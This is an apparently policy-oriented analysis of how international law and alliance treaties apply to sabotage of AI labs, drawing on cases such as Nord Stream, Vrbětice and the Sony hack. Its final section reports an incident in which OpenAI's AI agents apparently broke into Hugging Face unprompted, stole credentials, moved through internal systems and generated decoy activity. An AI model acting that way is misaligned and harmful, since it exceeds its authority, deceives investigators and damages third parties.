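Schmitt and Pakkam quote a test from two other scholars, Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó, for operations that cause no immediate physical harm. Such an operation could be an armed attack if it prevents a state from performing essential functions for a prolonged period, or clearly aims to, and can't easily be reversed. A state or an organised armed group must also be responsible. The wiping can't easily be reversed and a rival state carried it out, but it meets the requirement about essential functions only in the version with the ambulances and the tax office.

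Of the governments in the table that expressly say some non-physical harm can amount to an armed attack, only France, Norway and Italy belong to NATO. Even if those three agreed that the wiping was an armed attack, they would have to persuade allies with stricter views before the North Atlantic Council could invoke Article 5. These positions could change, though. Estonia plans to revise its own and has said that societies' growing dependence on digital services can lower the threshold for harmful effects.

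### Whether losing a strategic lead is the gravest harm

A government whose best lab had lost a year might say that all this attention to ambulances and broken chips misses the point. What it has lost is its lead over a dangerous rival, and that could matter more than any building. The argument has five steps:

1. The right of self-defence exists to protect a state's security and independence.
2. An attack is therefore grave if it greatly weakens the state, whether or not it breaks anything.
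3. The country that leads in AI may gain a decisive military advantage.
4. A delay of several months could cost a country that lead permanently.
5. The sabotage caused such a delay.

If all five are true, a corrupted training run could be graver than an explosion that kills twelve people.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 17* gives the first step some support, since it accepts that the ban on force is partly meant to protect national security. But it points out that many kinds of political and economic pressure can affect a country's security, and that "force" still covers only armed force and operations comparable to it. The second step is close to the view of the experts who would have counted the stock exchange crash as an armed attack, and is the step that stricter governments would reject.

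CNAS doubts the third step, which is the forecast behind MAIM. The fourth step depends on how far behind the country's other labs are. If one is only two months behind, an eight-month delay at the leading lab shortens the country's lead by about two months. The fifth step is hard to prove because training runs often disappoint even without sabotage.

The main legal objection is that an attack is judged by the harm it causes, not by the advantages the victim might otherwise have gained. Soviet spies stole the design of the American plutonium bomb in the 1940s and helped end the American nuclear monopoly years earlier than Washington had expected. It is hard to think of a more important strategic lead, yet neither Britain nor the United States claimed to have suffered an armed attack. Both prosecuted the spies they caught.

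Counting lost progress alone as an armed attack would also be awkward, because US export controls on advanced chips could then qualify. They are meant partly to slow China's AI labs, and China could say that they set them back by months or years. Supporters of the argument can reply that a country may refuse to sell its chips but may not break into someone else's computers. This is a good reply, but it means that sabotage is illegal because of the intrusion and the damage, since the lost lead is the same in both cases.

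The objection is strongest against the theft, where the lab loses only its advantage. It is weaker against the wiping, because the attackers destroyed an existing model and that caused the delay. If a state bombed a shipyard that was building an aircraft carrier, the victim's allies would surely consider how long the navy would have to wait for another one, because the delay would result from physical destruction. Germany's position leaves room for this reasoning, since it considers the strategic context along with destruction, injury and death. A lost lead could therefore make a borderline armed attack look graver, but under the law as most governments describe it, a lost lead could not make a purely digital delay an armed attack.

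The argument is also risky for a government to use, because the rival that sabotaged the lab can use it too. If a lead in AI is so decisive that losing it is like suffering an armed attack, the rival can say it faced the same danger while the lab was ahead. That would not make the rival's claim of self-defence valid, but the victim would have conceded the claim's most persuasive point.

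## Whether it matters that the lab is privately or foreign owned

An attack on a company's property can be an armed attack on the state where the property is located if the harm is serious enough. Foreign ownership makes little legal difference. Ownership matters more politically, since ministers and voters may be reluctant to risk a war over a company, especially a foreign one.

### Private property and the state

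States have authority over everything within their borders, private as well as public. According to Schmitt, a country's sovereignty therefore protects the cyber infrastructure on its territory, whoever owns it and whatever it is for, so a state that damages a company's servers abroad violates the sovereignty of the country they are in. On self-defence, the Tallinn experts treated a cross-border operation as an armed attack on a state if it was serious enough and harmed people or property on that state's territory, and they did not require the property to be public.

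NATO's members did not require the targets to be government-owned when they invoked Article 5 after the September 11 attacks. All four hijacked planes belonged to airlines, and a private developer had leased the World Trade Center seven weeks earlier. Because the hijackers also hit the Pentagon, the allies never had to decide whether the treaty covers an attack on private property alone, but most of the victims died in the towers.

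Some of the experts thought that an attack carried out purely for private reasons would not give the victim a right of self-defence, while others thought motive was irrelevant. If a foreign company paid criminals to burn down a competitor's data centre, the first group would leave the matter to the police. A government that bombs a lab to slow another country's progress in AI has a public motive, even if its own companies also profit.

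A violation of sovereignty is much less serious than an armed attack, but even that can be hard to establish after a cyberattack. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 05* imagines a campaign against banks and other important companies. Junk traffic disrupts them for several days, and malware then deletes so much data that some of their computers stop working. Most of the companies recover from backups, at substantial cost. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* reports agreement among its experts that disabling computers can violate sovereignty, but not on how badly the computers must fail. One proposal was that the damage must at least require reinstalling the operating system or other software.

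Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. After an intrusion at a lab in London, the British government would have to show that the intruders had broken some other rule, such as the ban on force or the ban on coercive interference in a state's affairs. France, by contrast, objects to any unauthorised penetration of French systems by another state. It would therefore consider the theft of weights from a lab in Paris illegal, while Britain might find that the same theft in London broke no international rule. Neither government would have grounds to call the theft an armed attack, but France could more easily justify countermeasures.

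### The flag and the owner

The International Court of Justice considered foreign ownership directly in the oil platforms case. The United States blamed Iran for the mining of a tanker, the *Texaco Caribbean*, on 10 August 1987, among other incidents. The ship was American-owned but did not fly the American flag. The Court held that, "whatever its ownership", an attack on the ship was "not in itself to be equated with an attack on" the United States.

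The *Sea Isle City* was the reverse case, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag. The Court noted that it was in Kuwaiti waters when the missile hit, but did not count its Kuwaiti origins against the American claim. An American flag was not enough by itself, though. The *Bridgeton* also flew one when it struck a mine in July 1987, but the Court found no proof that anyone had laid the mine to harm that ship or other American vessels.

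A ship on the high seas is outside every country's territory, so its flag shows which state it belongs to. For a data centre, the location shows this. American ownership did not make the mining of a tanker an attack on the United States, so it is unlikely to make the bombing of a building in London one. However, the Court's remark is brief and concerns ships, and the words "in itself" allow for other facts to matter.

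According to Schmitt, whether an attack on people or property outside their own country counts as an armed attack may depend on the extent of the damage, whether the property is public or private, the status of the victims, and whether the attackers chose them for their nationality. A serious enough attack on a government's non-commercial buildings abroad qualifies, as would a cyber operation that killed a head of state visiting another country. The experts could not agree about one that killed the chief executive of a state-owned company abroad. The head of a private lab has an even weaker connection with the state. If foreign agents killed her during a trip to Singapore, her government would struggle to call it an armed attack on its country, even though losing her might delay the lab more than a fire would.

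Governments can create a stronger connection to a lab. Estonia keeps copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the premises protection similar to an embassy's. A company cannot obtain this status for its own servers, but a government could store a copy of a lab's weights in a data centre with that protection. Anyone who destroyed that copy would be attacking the government's property as well as the company's.

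### When the owner and the site are in different countries

If the covert explosion happens at an American-owned lab in London, Britain is the victim, and the British government decides whether to ask for help. If it does ask, the United States must assist as a NATO member, just as Norway and Spain must. The parent company's losses do not add to that duty or give Washington a separate right to use force.

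American deaths would complicate the question because some governments claim a right to use force to protect their citizens abroad. They invoke it mainly to justify rescue missions, and many other governments reject it. A bombing leaves no one to rescue, so the United States would have to argue that the bombers attacked it by attacking Americans. It would need evidence that they chose the lab in order to attack Americans, and even then many governments would disagree.

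Since both countries belong to NATO, ownership would matter most if they disagreed about what to do. Britain might want to call the explosion an accident while it investigated. The United States could impose sanctions on its own authority, but it could not use force in Britain's defence without a British request.

A cyberattack might make both countries victims. Suppose hackers entered through the London office and wiped copies of the weights in England and Iowa. Under the view of spillover held by most of the Tallinn experts, each government could claim a separate armed attack if the harm on its own territory was serious enough. Deleted files alone would hardly support that claim, but wrecked equipment might.

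Suppose a French company runs its models on rented servers in Japan, and a drone strike destroys the building. Japan is the victim, so the United States must respond under its treaty with Japan. France, the only government with a financial stake in the company, would have no duty to act because it has no mutual defense treaty with Japan.

The table assumes that each attack is serious enough to be an armed attack.

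| Lab and site of the attack | State attacked | Who must help |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned lab in London | Britain | All other NATO members, including the United States |
| French company's servers in Sweden | Sweden | All other members of NATO and the EU, including France |
| French company's servers in Japan | Japan | The United States |
| French company's servers in Switzerland | Switzerland | Nobody |
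| Japanese-owned lab in California | United States | All other NATO members, Australia and the Philippines, but not Japan |

Cloud computing can make these results almost accidental, because a provider may move a customer's work between countries to save money or avoid an outage. The customer's managers may then not know which country their model is running in. If an attack physically destroys the servers, investigators can at least establish where the servers were.

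Nationality matters more in criminal law than under mutual defense treaties. According to Schmitt, a state may claim jurisdiction because the victim or the culprit is one of its nationals, because the crime had effects on its territory, or because it threatened national security. Several states can claim jurisdiction over the same incident. France could therefore charge hackers who wiped a French company's models stored in Japan, even though it could not claim to have suffered an armed attack.

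Which country can demand compensation also depends on the company's nationality, but usually not on its shareholders'. In 1970 the International Court of Justice held that Belgium could not bring a claim for a Canadian company just because most of its shareholders were Belgian. If a British subsidiary of an American firm were sabotaged, normally only Britain could bring a claim for it.

A foreign owner may have no remedy in wartime. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) describes how the US Navy, during the Spanish-American War in 1898, cut the telegraph cables of a British company whose contracts with Spain required it to carry official messages. Britain sought compensation on the company's behalf, but in 1923 a tribunal ruled that the United States owed nothing because cutting the cables was a legitimate act of war. A state that sabotaged a lab in peacetime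 could not use this defence.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran said it attacked data centres in two countries in 2026 because of what an American company's computers were doing. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune, though it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at it. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls the strikes the first documented case of anyone deliberately targeting commercial data centres in a military operation.

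The drones caused fires and power cuts, and the water that put out the fires did more damage. Amazon divides its data centres in each region into separate zones so that one can take over if another fails. Abuwasel reports that two of the three zones in the UAE went down together, so the usual backup arrangements failed. Three large Emirati banks had outages, as did payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon announced in September that it could not recover data stored only in one of the Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was also effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible.

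Iranian state television claimed that Iran's Revolutionary Guards carried out the strikes "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Iranian media also claimed, Abuwasel writes, that the US military was using AI systems hosted by Amazon, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. No public evidence shows that these particular data centres did military work. Just Security considers it unlikely that they held sensitive American data, because US rules generally require cloud companies to store military data in the United States or on American bases. They might still have been running AI for military use, since it helps to have the computers nearby.

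Legal commentators have mostly discussed whether Iran's strikes broke the law of armed conflict. Under that law, a building's use matters more than its owner. A Pentagon contract with Amazon would not make every Amazon data centre a lawful target, because the particular building must contribute to military operations and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, think the strikes were probably war crimes. Just Security finds too little public information for a definitive judgment.

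None of this settles whether the strikes were armed attacks that gave the victims a right of self-defence. Just Security expressly leaves that question aside, and Moffet and Travers and UNIDIR also focus on how wars are fought. An attacker that starts a war illegally can still choose a lawful target. A lab that works for the armed forces may therefore be a legitimate target once a war is under way, but this doesn't give a rival the right to start a war by bombing the lab.

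Just Security concludes that Iran's bombardment began an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain, partly because Iran hit targets there that were not American bases, such as the Amazon data centres. By this reasoning, a strike on American-owned commercial property counts as hostilities against the country where the property is located. An armed conflict can begin with less violence than an armed attack requires, but the same territorial reasoning would apply if missiles hit a foreign-owned lab in London.

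Amazon's nationality still seems to have been the reason Iran chose the buildings. After the strikes, an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included offices and infrastructure belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by RUSI, a defence institute in London. The paper suggests that Iran may have hoped to frighten investors away from the Gulf and hurt the American stock market, but Amazon's shares rose by about 3 per cent. By the Tallinn experts' reasoning, a government has a stronger claim to have been attacked too if a target was chosen for its owner's nationality. The United States didn't need to make that argument because it was already at war with Iran.

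Iran's strikes are a useful precedent for an open missile strike, since they show that a government might attack a commercial data centre and admit it. They are much less useful as a precedent for covert sabotage. Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at its neighbours, so no government had to decide whether a defence treaty would cover damage to a few data centres on its own. The strikes also caused physical damage, and Iran claimed responsibility for them. A corrupted training run would involve neither, and the government facing one would also have to decide whether to reveal it. Gulf governments could not have hidden the strikes, because banks stopped working and smoke was visible across the city.

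### Sony Pictures and the choice of words

North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures in 2014 is closer to an attack a lab might suffer. The film studio is in California, but its parent company, Sony, is Japanese. On 24 November hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace disabled thousands of the studio's computers with malware that erased their contents. They had already stolen unreleased films, private emails and employees' personal details, which they began to publish. They demanded that the studio drop *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, and threatened cinemas that showed it. Sony cancelled the release, but later offered the film online and in a few hundred cinemas.

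The FBI blamed North Korea for the attack on 19 December, and North Korea denied responsibility. President Obama promised a proportionate response, but two days later he called the attack very costly "cyber vandalism" and said he did not consider it an act of war. Senator John McCain described it as a new form of warfare, and Jeh Johnson, the homeland security secretary, said it was an attack on freedom of expression as well as on a company. On 2 January 2015 Obama imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations and ten individuals.

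Obama's choice of words limited the response. "Act of war" is more a political phrase than a legal one, but using it would have put pressure on him to respond with force. "Vandalism" suggests property damage, which the police normally handle. The United States did not ask its allies to invoke Article 5, although NATO had accepted at Wales less than three months earlier that a cyberattack could lead to its invocation.

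The limited damage better explains Washington's restraint after the Sony hack than the company's private, Japanese ownership does. The hackers killed nobody and destroyed mostly data, and Sony expected to spend only about $35 million on investigating and repairing the damage in that financial year. Washington's response was not much stronger when a government agency was the victim. In 2015 it discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the personnel records of more than 20 million people, and it treated the theft as espionage.

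The United States treated the attack on Sony as its own concern, even though the company was foreign-owned. It led the investigation and imposed the sanctions, while Japan condemned the attack and offered support. If hackers wiped the weights of a Japanese-owned lab in California, the United States would presumably take the lead again. The harm would be far greater, since the wiping in the test cases costs more than 80 times what Sony expected to spend. But the government would have the same incentive to describe the attack in words that left it free to respond less forcefully.

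### What critical-infrastructure status changes

A government can make it clearer that a company's security is a national concern by designating its facilities as critical infrastructure. RUSI notes that the EU, Britain and the United States already treat data centres as critical or essential. Britain added them to its list of critical national infrastructure in September 2024. A dedicated team of officials now monitors threats to them, and the government promised them priority help from its cybersecurity agency during an incident. Ministers put a bill before Parliament in November 2025 to give larger data centres legal duties on security and reporting.

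The EU goes further with its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which requires cloud companies and data-centre operators to manage security risks and warn the authorities within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. The directive's list of sectors has no separate category for AI developers, so a lab that rents its servers may not be covered even though the company that owns them is. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure.

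Designating a lab as critical infrastructure may help an alliance most through early reporting. A government that hears about burned-out chips within a day has a better chance of connecting them with a fire at another site. Designation also gives the victim's government a better argument under the French, Norwegian and Italian positions on cyberattacks, which mention critical infrastructure. That government would still have to show that the disruption was severe enough.

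Designation may also make an attack more embarrassing for the attacker. In 2015 a group of UN experts from 20 countries, including Russia, China and the United States, agreed that states should not conduct cyber operations that breach their international obligations and intentionally damage critical infrastructure. The commitment is voluntary, and a later group accepted that each state decides which infrastructure it considers critical. A government that lists its data centres can at least accuse a state that sabotages them of breaking this commitment. President Biden used the American list in June 2021, when he gave Vladimir Putin the names of 16 sectors that he wanted Russia not to attack.

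But designating a company as critical infrastructure does not turn an attack on it into an armed attack. The designation is a decision under domestic law, and neither allies nor rivals have to accept it. If it could lower the threshold for an armed attack, any government could expand its right to use force by adding industries to a list. The American list is broad enough to include film studios, in the same sector as casinos and shopping centres. Sony Pictures was therefore arguably critical infrastructure when it was hacked in 2014, but this had no visible effect on how Obama described the hack, which he called "cybervandalism" rather than an act of war.

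Designating a data centre may also fail to protect the models stored there. In the test case where hackers wipe the weights and backups, the chips, cooling and power supply keep working. The operator could truthfully report no outage at its building, even though its tenant had lost every model it owned. For the policy to cover that loss, a government would have to designate the lab itself or the services that depend on its models.

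Ownership also complicates physical protection. UNIDIR points out that companies build data centres as commercial sites, without military threats in mind, and that some are the size of small cities. RUSI's researchers ask whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-owned data centres on their territory, and what the owners should do in return. Taxpayers in London or Paris may not want to pay for air defences around an American company's buildings. But a government would find it easier to persuade its allies that an attack on the site was an attack on the country if it had stationed soldiers there than if it had left security to the company's guards.

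## Proving who was responsible for covert sabotage

Before an alliance can act against a saboteur, someone has to establish that the damage was deliberate, find out who caused it, and show that a foreign state was responsible for their actions. Usually the lab's engineers look for the fault, police and intelligence agencies look for the culprits, and government lawyers decide whether the culprits' ties to a foreign government are close enough to make that government responsible.

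Doubt at each stage of an investigation makes the overall conclusion less certain. Suppose investigators are 90 per cent sure that someone interfered with a lab's training run. If someone did, they are 80 per cent sure which hackers were responsible, and if they have the right hackers, they are 80 per cent sure that a rival state was behind them. The chance that all three conclusions are right is about 58 per cent. A government might impose sanctions on those odds, but it would be reckless to start a war.

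### When a state is responsible for what others do

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as binding custom. *Beyond state-centrism* (Schmitt and Watts, 2016) applies these rules to hacking.

A state is responsible for what its organs do, such as its army and intelligence services, even when officers exceed their orders. The same is true of a company that the state's law authorises to do government work. If an army hires a firm to conduct offensive cyber operations, the state is responsible for what the firm does in that role, including operations the state told it to avoid.

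A state is responsible for sabotage by people outside its government only if it instructed, directed or controlled the operation. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice required "effective control". Schmitt and Watts take this to mean that the state decides which operations a group carries out and can approve or forbid them. Money, training, equipment and help with planning are not enough, so the Court did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' atrocities. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it for state responsibility in 2007.

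A state can also become responsible for an act after it happens by adopting the act as its own. Iran did this in 1979, when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran and kept the hostages there. Praising a group of hackers would not alone make a state responsible for what they did.

| Who corrupted the training run? | Is the rival state responsible for it? |
|---|---|
| Officers of its intelligence service | Yes, even if they exceeded their orders |
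| An employee of the lab, whom the service pays and tells which files to alter | Yes, because the employee acts on instructions |
| A hacker group that receives money and malware but picks its own targets | Probably not |
| Hackers with orders only to steal, who spoil the run on their own initiative | Probably not for the spoiled run |
| Patriotic hackers whom a minister later praises | No, unless the state adopts the operation as its own |

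A rival could exploit the third row by equipping a criminal gang and letting it choose which labs to attack. The rival would still break international law. According to Schmitt and Watts, financing such a group is unlawful intervention in another country's affairs, and giving it malware and training can be a use of force if the group's operations are destructive enough. But the Nicaragua judgment did not treat supplying weapons as an armed attack, and supplying malware is hard to distinguish from that.

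A victim state has other options if it can't connect the hackers to a government. A state must not knowingly let others use computers on its territory to harm another state unlawfully. If that state knows about a continuing operation and does nothing reasonable to stop it, the victim may take countermeasures, such as hacking back into the servers. These must be proportionate to the state's failure to act, which may be much less serious than the damage the hackers did. The victim can also plead necessity if it faces a "grave and imminent peril" to an essential interest. It may then disable foreign servers without proving that any state was involved. Both options could help a lab while hackers are still inside its systems, but neither amounts to collective self-defence.

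It is less clear whether an armed attack must have a state behind it. In 2001 NATO required only that the September 11 attacks had come from abroad, and al-Qaeda, which carried them out, was not a state. The International Court of Justice suggested in 2004 that the right of self-defence applies to attacks by states, and governments still disagree about this. The disagreement would matter more if a terrorist group bombed a lab than if a rival state covertly sabotaged one, because an alliance that wants to stop the rival from doing it again must hold it responsible anyway.

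### How much proof an alliance needs

In the oil platforms case, the United States had to prove that an armed attack had occurred and that Iran was responsible. Its evidence about the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City* included pictures of missile sites and testimony from Kuwaiti officers. It also cited a threat by Iran's president, Ali Khamenei, who had reportedly said three months earlier that Iran would attack the Americans if they did not leave the region. The judges found the evidence insufficient. The threat did not show that Iran had carried out the later attack, and the judges gave little weight to publications that blamed Iran because they could not tell what evidence those publications had relied on.

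The evidence about the mine that damaged the USS *Samuel B. Roberts* was stronger. Other mines in the same area had serial numbers matching those of Iranian mines, including some found aboard an Iranian ship. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Investigators at a lab would often have evidence of the same kind, such as malware that resembles a rival's earlier tools. That resemblance is probably weaker evidence than a matching serial number, because other hackers can copy or buy malware.

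The judges never said how certain they needed to be. Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised them for this in a separate opinion, noting general agreement only that graver accusations need more convincing evidence. The Court had been more explicit in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in Albanian waters. It accepted that a victim who cannot investigate on another state's territory may rely more on circumstantial evidence, but said the inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt.

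The mutual defense treaties set no standard of proof, and allies can invoke them without a court approving the evidence. In 2001 the allies relied on a classified briefing that Lord Robertson called "clear and compelling", but his description did not set a rule. The 2015 UN norms on cyber operations call for governments to substantiate their accusations, but the norms are voluntary. The United States and Britain deny that they have any legal duty to publish their evidence.

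One government can therefore accept an intelligence agency's "high confidence" while another insists on proof that would convince a criminal court. A reluctant ally can always ask for more evidence, and its doubts may be sincere, particularly if the best evidence comes from a source the victim refuses to reveal. But an alliance that uses force on weak evidence might have to defend its decision much later. The Court ruled on the American attacks in the Gulf about 15 years after they happened.

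### Three acts of sabotage and how long they took to solve

Two of the three cases below had private targets, and the third involved private companies' goods in a state-owned depot. In each case, investigators had physical wreckage to examine, which most cyberattacks do not leave.

| Case | Ownership of the target | Harm | Time until public blame | What allies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rainbow Warrior*, New Zealand, 1985 | Greenpeace, the environmental organisation | One man dead, ship sunk | About ten weeks until France admitted it | The United States and Britain did not condemn France |
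| Vrbětice, Czechia, 2014 | A state-owned depot that rented warehouses to private arms companies | Two men dead, two warehouses of ammunition destroyed | Six and a half years | NATO expressed solidarity; Slovakia and the Baltic states expelled seven Russian diplomats |
| Nord Stream, Baltic Sea, 2022 | Companies in which Russia's Gazprom had a controlling stake; German firms held part of Nord Stream 1 | Nobody hurt, three of four pipelines ruptured | More than three and a half years until German prosecutors accused Ukrainian authorities | NATO condemned the sabotage within days and increased naval patrols, but named no culprit |

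#### The *Rainbow Warrior*

On 10 July 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior* with two mines in Auckland harbour. The ship was about to lead a protest against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. Fernando Pereira, a photographer on board, drowned. Witnesses had noted the registration number of a suspicious van. Within two days the police were questioning a couple who claimed to be Swiss honeymooners but were officers of France's foreign intelligence service.

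New Zealand therefore had two of the culprits almost at once, but France denied ordering the attack, and an official French inquiry cleared the government in August. Prime Minister Laurent Fabius admitted responsibility on 22 September, after reports in the French press. Attributing the attack to France was then legally simple, because the agents belonged to an organ of the French state. The two captured agents pleaded guilty to manslaughter, and in 1986 France apologised and paid New Zealand $7 million under a settlement by the UN secretary-general.

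Better proof would not have brought New Zealand more support. France was an important ally of Britain and the United States, and Washington was already quarrelling with New Zealand over nuclear ships. A country could face a similar problem if a friendly government sabotaged one of its AI labs, perhaps out of fear of what the lab was building. If both countries belonged to NATO, the accused government could block a joint decision in the North Atlantic Council.

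#### Vrbětice

The first explosion at the Vrbětice ammunition depot, on 16 October 2014, killed two employees of a company that rented a warehouse there. Another warehouse blew up in December, and specialists were still clearing unexploded ammunition from the site in 2020. Investigators initially considered careless handling of the ammunition as a possible cause.

A breakthrough came in 2018, when Britain accused two Russian military intelligence officers of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. Czech investigators connected the same men with a request, made under different names, to visit the depot in October 2014. On 17 April 2021 the Czech government publicly blamed Russian military intelligence and expelled 18 Russian embassy staff. Russia denied involvement. Czech police shelved the case in 2024, saying they had established that Russian agents were responsible but could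 not get Russia's cooperation.

Ownership also affected how the government described the explosions. Prime Minister Andrej Babiš first said that the agents had attacked a Bulgarian arms trader's goods, not Czechia itself, but he later apologised. His first description was wrong under the territorial reasoning that lawyers apply to private property, since the explosions killed people and destroyed buildings on Czech soil. But a prime minister who wanted to avoid a confrontation over a bombed AI lab might describe the attack in the same way.

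#### Nord Stream

Investigators soon established that the explosions at the Nord Stream pipelines on 26 September 2022 were sabotage, but identifying the culprits was harder. Nord Stream 1 had previously carried about half the gas Germany needed each year, though neither pipeline was delivering gas at the time. Seismic records showed the explosions, and recovered metal carried traces of two military explosives. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024 without charging anyone, while Germany continued its own.

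The German case depends on many small pieces of evidence, which the Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2025) set out when it refused to release the main suspect. A middleman chartered a yacht, the *Andromeda*, and asked for one without the usual tracking system. Its crew showed Polish border guards forged Bulgarian identity cards. In January 2023 investigators found traces of the same two explosives below deck, particularly on a cabin table. A passenger had used a forged Ukrainian passport on the way home from the yacht, and experts matched its photograph to the one in the suspect's genuine passport.

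The BGH judges inferred that a foreign state had very probably ordered and directed the attack. The bombers had used military explosives and false identity papers, the operation required skill and good training, and its apparent purpose, stopping Russian gas from reaching Germany, was political. This was a finding of strong suspicion, which is enough to hold someone before trial but not to convict him.

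The suspect's lawyers also argued that the attack was obviously a state operation, hoping to claim immunity for a soldier acting on orders. The judges replied that such immunity does not cover covert sabotage that infringes another state's sovereignty, and cited the *Rainbow Warrior* as a comparable case. In their view, the bombing infringed German sovereignty even though private companies owned the pipelines and the bombs went off outside German waters. Germany had supported the project politically, and the sections of pipe on German territory had become useless. This reasoning would be less helpful to a lab that lost only rented servers abroad, since no part of the damaged structure would be in its own country.

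In July 2026, prosecutors went further and alleged that the suspect, then a Ukrainian army officer, and six accomplices had acted "on the orders of state authorities in Ukraine" (Ford, 2026, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*). He denies the charges. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Ukraine's prosecutor general have both denied Ukrainian involvement, and the prosecutor general proposed a joint investigation (Taha, 2026, *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts*).

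The suspect, Serhii Kuznietsov, went on trial in Hamburg on 14 October 2026, the first person tried over the explosions, according to AFP's *Ukraine ex-military officer stands trial over Nord Stream sabotage* (2026). His lawyers argued that Ukrainian secrecy rules prevented him from defending himself, but on 27 October the judges rejected a request to end the case, according to ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial over Nord Stream* (2026). By early December the court had held nearly a third of the planned hearings, which run until June 2027, and there was no date for a verdict, according to *Следствие подвели* (2026), an article in the pro-government Russian newspaper Izvestia.

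Germany's allies have differed in how much they have helped it pursue the Nord Stream suspects. Italy arrested Kuznietsov in August 2025 and handed him over in November. Croatia arrested a second suspect in August 2026, but he has applied for asylum there to avoid extradition, ABC News reports in *A former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over sabotage of Nord Stream* (2026). Poland refused to extradite another alleged conspirator, according to DW's *Germany* (2026). Allies may agree that sabotage took place but disagree about whether to punish the culprit, especially when they sympathise with the motive.

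### Why a slow investigation weakens self-defence

Delay can make a forceful response look like revenge, and Vrbětice is an extreme example. If the Czech government had bombed a Russian intelligence base in 2021, more than six years after the explosions, the bombing would have been an illegal punishment unless the government had evidence that Russia was about to carry out a similar attack.

Like force, countermeasures may not be used to punish, as Schmitt and Watts stress. But under the 2001 articles a victim may use them to press for compensation, so they remain available longer than force does. Other responses hardly depend on timing. A government can expel diplomats at any time and, if its own laws allow, prosecute a bomber decades later.

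An alliance that acts quickly to avoid this problem risks using force against the wrong country. Several Western countries initially blamed Russia for the Nord Stream sabotage, as ABC News notes. If NATO had attacked Russian ships in October 2022 and the German prosecutors turn out to be right, it would have punished Russia for sabotage by Ukraine, which many NATO members were arming.

A long investigation can occasionally strengthen the case for self-defence. Once Czech investigators had connected Vrbětice with Salisbury, the explosions looked like part of a longer campaign by the same intelligence service. If evidence from an old attack on a lab showed that the saboteurs were preparing another, the allies could use force to prevent it, provided it was imminent. Some investigations are also much faster, such as Albania's in 2022, when it publicly blamed Iran less than two months after a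 cyberattack.

### A training run that may simply have failed

Ordinary faults could easily hide sabotage of a training run. While training its Llama 3 model on a cluster of 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, most of them from hardware faults. A model can also turn out badly because of poor data, a programming mistake or an idea that worked only on a small scale.

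The lab could look for sabotage by comparing its training data with an archived copy or by repeating part of the run on different chips. But an identical result is hard to get because tiny differences in the order of calculations can build up in a large run. Repeating even a tenth of a $900 million run might cost $90 million. Managers who thought they had an ordinary fault would probably rather spend that money on the next model.

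Responsibility is even harder to prove when a rival state pays a lab employee to carry out the sabotage. Suppose she changes one setting that controls how quickly the model learns. She has permission to change it, and an honest colleague might have made the same change by mistake. A bombing is obviously deliberate, but investigators might never learn that this change was sabotage unless they found payments or messages from the rival. Those records would also provide much of the evidence needed to show that she acted on a state's instructions.

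In the test case, six months after the interference begins, the lab discovers why its model performs so poorly. If identifying the state behind it then took as long as France took to admit responsibility in 1985, the allies would know who did it more than eight months after the sabotage began. If the investigation took as long as the one at Vrbětice, it would end when the damaged model was already several generations out of date.

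The lab's government would also have to persuade allies to trust technical evidence that few of them could check. The relevant files would contain some of the lab's most valuable secrets, which the company might not want foreign officials to read. The government could instead ask a small group of allied experts to examine the evidence at the lab, but other allies would still have to trust the experts' conclusions.

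### A break-in by another company's AI

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run its own code, then stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that AI agents had carried out the whole operation. The company did not know which model the agents used and named no attacker. It had found no tampering with its public models, and it reported the incident to the police.

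An allied government reading that account might reasonably have suspected a foreign intelligence service, because the intruder was patient and skilled, wanted internal data and generated decoy activity. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Investigators from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and the nonprofit Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened.

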